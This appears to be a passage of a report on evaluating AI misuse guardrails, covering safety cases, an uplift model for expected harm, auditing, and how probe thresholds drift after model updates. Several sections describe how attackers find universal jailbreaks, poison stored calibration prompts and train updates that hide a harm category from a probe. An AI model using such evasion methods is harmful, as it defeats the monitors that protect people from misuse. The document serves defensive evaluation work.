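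Adding the percentiles of separate layers doesn't give the percentile for the whole system. Suppose each of four layers takes 10 ms for 96% of messages and 300 ms for the other 4%. Each layer's 95th percentile is 10 ms, and the four add up to 40 ms. But 15% of messages are slow in at least one layer, so the 95th percentile for the whole system is 330 ms. Dewangan and Msahli call their 118 ms a "cumulative" figure for the layers but don't say whether they timed complete messages or added the layers' percentiles. Elsewhere they give the 95th percentile as around 5 ms.

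The Guarded-V2X study compares the 118 ms delay with a 150 ms limit that it says vehicle safety standards mandate, but it cites no such standard. *Service requirements for V2X services* (2022), from the mobile-network standards body 3GPP, doesn't contain that limit. It allows 100 ms for a message between a vehicle and roadside equipment, 20 ms for a warning just before a crash, and 1,000 ms for a message to a server. These limits cover only the network, so a guardrail's delay is additional. The study's simulated network had an average round trip of 50 ms, which brings the total to 168 ms, above the 150 ms limit.

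Other operators set the delay limit by what users will notice. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail at Uber that checks both the request and the answer, with a target of under 100 ms at the 90th percentile for each check. If one check in ten misses that target and slow checks occur independently, about 19% of exchanges will include at least one slow check. The limit also affects which errors the guardrail makes. The fastest model Uber tried had a median delay of 81 ms but approved only 49–67% of legitimate requests, while the model it chose took 95 ms and approved 99–100%. To keep delays predictable, the system also rejects the 2.1% of production prompts that are too long, without checking their content. An evaluation that counted only the classifier's wrong blocks would miss any legitimate requests among them.

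## What evidence justifies deployment, and when does it expire?

To decide whether a developer should release a model, someone has to estimate how much harm could come from the attacks that still get through, and judge how much is acceptable. A detection rate of 95% or a price of $14,000 per jailbreak isn't enough to decide this. A safety case sets out the reasoning so that others can check it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, takes its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard, which defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

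If a model can't help someone cause a particular harm, the developer can justify deployment by showing this, without guardrails against that harm. Once the model can help, the case for deployment has to rest on the guardrails. Passing a minimum test such as FAR.AI's isn't enough to make that case, and Timm and colleagues say that a full safety case also needs detailed modelling of the risk.

Companies have often decided whether to deploy a model less formally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that OpenAI's framework listed possible tests of its safeguards without committing the company to run them. An internal advisory group would judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. Even if the group judges well, outsiders can't check its decision unless the company said beforehand which results would stop the release.

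### From hours of effort to expected harm

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published an example of a more explicit method. According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the aim is to connect test results to a risk threshold that developers can use when deciding on a release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents the example, in which a hypothetical developer has an assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that, with its safeguards on, the assistant adds no more than some amount T to the expected harm each year. A novice is defined as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks.

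The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get past the guardrails. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps of an attempt to cause harm, and paid attackers try to get as many answered as they can. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unguarded model's answer. This produces a curve for each attacker of requests answered against hours spent. The curve shows whether the tenth answer takes as long as the first or takes almost no time because the attacker has found a universal jailbreak, which a single success rate or price would not show.

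Account bans need separate treatment, because testers who keep losing their accounts don't find many jailbreaks. In the main test, the system notifies attackers when it would have banned them but doesn't ban them. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time to the attacker's total for each ban. Suppose an attacker gets 20 answers in 40 hours and would have lost five accounts. If a new account takes six hours to get, the developer records 70 hours.

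An "uplift model" then converts effort into harm:

expected harm per year = a × D × average chance that an attempt succeeds

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The average chance depends on how long people are willing to keep trying. Guardrails lower it by using up some of that time. If a novice makes Q requests a month, r requests take r/Q months on the unguarded model. With guardrails, the same progress takes an additional E(r) months, which comes from the measured curves:

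chance with guardrails after r/Q + E(r) months = chance without guardrails after r/Q months

Suppose there are ten attempts a year, half lasting two months and half lasting six, and that a success would kill 1,000 people. Getting past the guardrails takes as long as the rest of the work, so two months with guardrails achieve what one month would without them. If the unguarded model gives a 0.4% chance of success after one month and 2% after three, these (invented) figures follow:

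| | Two-month attempts | Six-month attempts | Average | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 30 |
| Assistant without guardrails | 1.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 300 |
| Assistant with guardrails | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 120 |

The assistant adds 270 expected deaths a year without guardrails and 90 with them. If T, the maximum acceptable number of added deaths a year, is 100, the developer could release it with the guardrails. If T is 50, the developer would have to improve them first.

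### Acting before the threshold

The case also has to hold after release, when many more people start looking for jailbreaks. The developer Clymer and colleagues describe keeps paying attackers throughout deployment and lets them search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as a criminal could. If the risk model predicts that risk will pass the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the guardrails or restrict access.

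To check whether responding within a month is quick enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes every safeguard useless. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the threshold, because novices still needed time to complete an attempt. They conclude that a month is short enough, but that month begins when the developer notices the problem, which leaves at most two months to notice it. The margin disappears for harms that take only a few days or a few requests, and Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make for those.

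### The weakest assumptions

The estimate of added deaths is proportional to a and D, which no test of the guardrails can measure. If experts estimate five attempts a year instead of ten, the estimate falls from 90 deaths to 45, and an assistant that failed a threshold of 50 now passes. Changing that guess lowers the estimate as much as improving the guardrails enough to halve the harm.

The model also assumes that releasing the assistant doesn't encourage more people to try. If attempts rose from ten to 15 a year, expected deaths with guardrails would be 180, which is 150 more than with no assistant, instead of 90 more.

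Another assumption is that attackers make the same requests as they would to an unguarded model and only spend longer on them. If the guardrails were perfect and nobody ever got an answer, the equation would give attackers no chance of success, although people without any assistant succeed 0.3% of the time in the example. The assistant would then appear to save 30 lives a year, because the equation leaves out attackers who give up on the assistant and turn to other sources, such as a library. A developer can correct this by never letting the estimated success rate with guardrails fall below the rate without an assistant.

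Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, and call the result a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They suggest choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies for no benefit. The model is probably most useful for showing which estimates could reverse a decision. In the example, a developer would learn more from better evidence about the number of attempts than from measuring E(r) more precisely.

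### GovAI's proposed standard

Two companies could each write a careful safety case and still leave readers unable to compare them. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from a research organisation on AI governance, makes seven recommendations:

1. Report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, with false-positive rates on harmless prompts.
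2. Report robustness in a standard way, including how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how capable the model is when they do.
3. Report separately on each major way of offering the model.
4. State how the requirements become stricter as the model becomes more useful for biological misuse, even within one official capability tier.
5. Report how new findings lead to a reassessment of the safeguards.
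6. Give vetted researchers access to more capable versions as models become scientifically useful.
7. Add other oversight where those researchers face looser restrictions.

The third recommendation would correct a common omission. A company may offer the same model in a public chatbot, through another company's cloud service and to approved laboratories, with different guardrails in each. If attacks succeed 2% of the time in the chatbot and 60% of the time in the laboratory version, each figure applies only to the version tested. The 60% rate might be acceptable if the company vets laboratories well, which a jailbreak test doesn't measure.

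GovAI argues that current evaluations focus on safeguards around the model and neglect other parts of the system, including access controls and monitoring after release. It outlines a preliminary framework for combining all these parts into "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a deployment is adequately protected against particular kinds of attacker. A combined level could conceal a weakness in one part unless the standard sets a minimum for each.

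Some shared measurements of safeguards already exist. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces a benchmark that tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests and answer legitimate ones.

Without an agreed standard, governments may improvise. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says US officials raised doubts about the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable in informal conversations. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions. Nobody had agreed in advance what evidence would justify stopping the release or allowing it to resume.

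The EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap. It requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, but Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, point out that the Act doesn't specify which tests provide meaningful evidence. They graded 18 models on altered versions of public test questions. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted only the worst answer to each question instead of the average. Part of that drop comes from the scoring method. If a model had an independent 90% chance of answering each of five versions safely, it would average 90%, but all five answers would be safe for only 59% of questions. A regulator who sets a pass mark therefore also has to specify how to combine the answers.

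### Who checks the developer's case

Outside assessment was expanding in late 2026, but from a low base. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that external evaluators often get limited access to models and little information or time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance. They think the first is the highest that current practice reaches and the top two aren't yet feasible.

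In December, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. OpenAI had already announced four outside assessors, covering alignment, safeguards and monitoring, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

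What an assessment covers matters as much as the access assessors get. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The review is useful, but it won't show whether the guardrails stop people from misusing the model.

Even a thorough audit can become misleading within days if the system changes. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that each finding list the assumptions behind it and expire automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

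### How a model update makes a threshold obsolete

One such assumption is that a probe's threshold still has the error rate it was set for. Shire and Kim found that updating the guarded model can make this assumption false. The worst of the 16 public updates they tested, which turned Mistral-7B from a raw language model into a chatbot, raised the probe's false-positive rate from about 1% to 15%, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911.

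AUROC can miss such a large change because it depends only on how prompts are ranked. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. An update then multiplies every score by 1.3 and adds 1. The ranking doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same. But the threshold is now only about one standard deviation above the harmless average, and it flags about 15% of harmless prompts. It would have to rise to 4.03 to flag 1% again.

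Real updates don't move every score so neatly, but this explanation fits most of the results. Shire and Kim tried to reproduce the change in false positives using only the change in the average and spread of the harmless scores. In a group of 63 combinations of update and probe layer, their estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change about 90% of the time, compared with 73% when they used the average alone.

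Scores can also move down, which is more dangerous. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe's detection rate fell from 74% to 37%. AUROC again hardly changed, falling from 0.978 to 0.973. False positives fell by about 95%, so an operator who relied on user complaints would have thought the guardrail had improved.

The size of these changes may not be typical. Shire and Kim studied models of at most 9 billion parameters, and four later training steps on two other models changed the false-positive rate by less than a quarter. But an operator can't tell how large an update's effect is without measuring it.

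### Resetting the threshold safely

An operator can restore the false-positive rate by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and using their new scores to reset the threshold. The operator needs the stored prompts because the old scores are no use, but doesn't need new labels.

Resetting the threshold after an update doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. In the worst case, the Mistral probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 79% after it, because scores for harmful prompts had risen along with scores for harmless ones. Resetting the threshold lowered detection to 35%, below the original 40%. An operator who checked only the false-positive rate would have missed that loss.

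The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. Ten high-scoring harmful prompts among 1,000 can ruin the new threshold, and in four of nine comparisons, five were enough to lower detection by at least ten percentage points. Live traffic is a risky substitute even if nobody tampers with it. Shire and Kim tried having the probe flag the same share of all traffic before and after an update. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% at the same time, the detection rate fell to between 21% and 32%, so a wave of attacks would make the guardrail miss a larger share of harmful prompts.

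To re-measure detection, the operator needs labelled harmful prompts that attackers haven't seen, with enough from each category of harm. Shire and Kim showed why by training malicious updates that hid one category from the probe. For one of the three categories they targeted, three of five attempts cut detection by at least ten points without triggering checks on AUROC or the overall false-positive rate. A check on 47 to 99 secret harmful prompts per category caught all three. But they designed that check after seeing the attack, and didn't test it against an attacker who knew about it.

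### When to test again

A new model version is only one reason to retest. These events can each invalidate part of the evidence:

| Event | What it may change | Stages to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the guarded model | A probe's scores, the model's own refusals, and the harm it can help with | Calibration for a probe, then validation and stress testing; finding weaknesses too if the model has new dangerous abilities |
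| New policy | Which texts count as harmful | All four, with relabelled texts |
| New user group or language | Ordinary requests, and who might attack | Calibration and validation; stress testing if the group brings new attackers, languages or access |
| New tool, such as web browsing | The routes by which harm can pass | All four |
| New attack class | What attackers can do | Stress testing; all four if the developer retrains the guardrail in response |

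A guard model that reads only the user's prompt scores that prompt the same after the model it protects changes, so the developer can keep its threshold. But the new model may refuse fewer of the attacks that the guard model misses, so the system still needs a new stress test. When a new attack class appears, the developer can keep the validation results unless the guardrail has to change.

The safety case can also expire while every guardrail works exactly as before. Suppose it takes 40 hours to get past the guardrails and the assistant saves a novice 20 hours of work, so misusing it isn't worth the effort. If the next version saves 200 hours, the same 40-hour barrier no longer deters anyone, and the developer has to recalculate the expected harm.

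Few companies could repeat thousands of hours of human attacks for every update. Developers can easily rerun stored harmless prompts, secret harmful prompts and known attacks each time, and repeat the full stress test only when an event in the table occurs or those results change unexpectedly. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar mixture of automated monitoring, reviews after major changes and periodic deeper assessments. The stored tests can't reveal attacks that nobody has recorded yet, so developers also need people to look for new ones between full stress tests.
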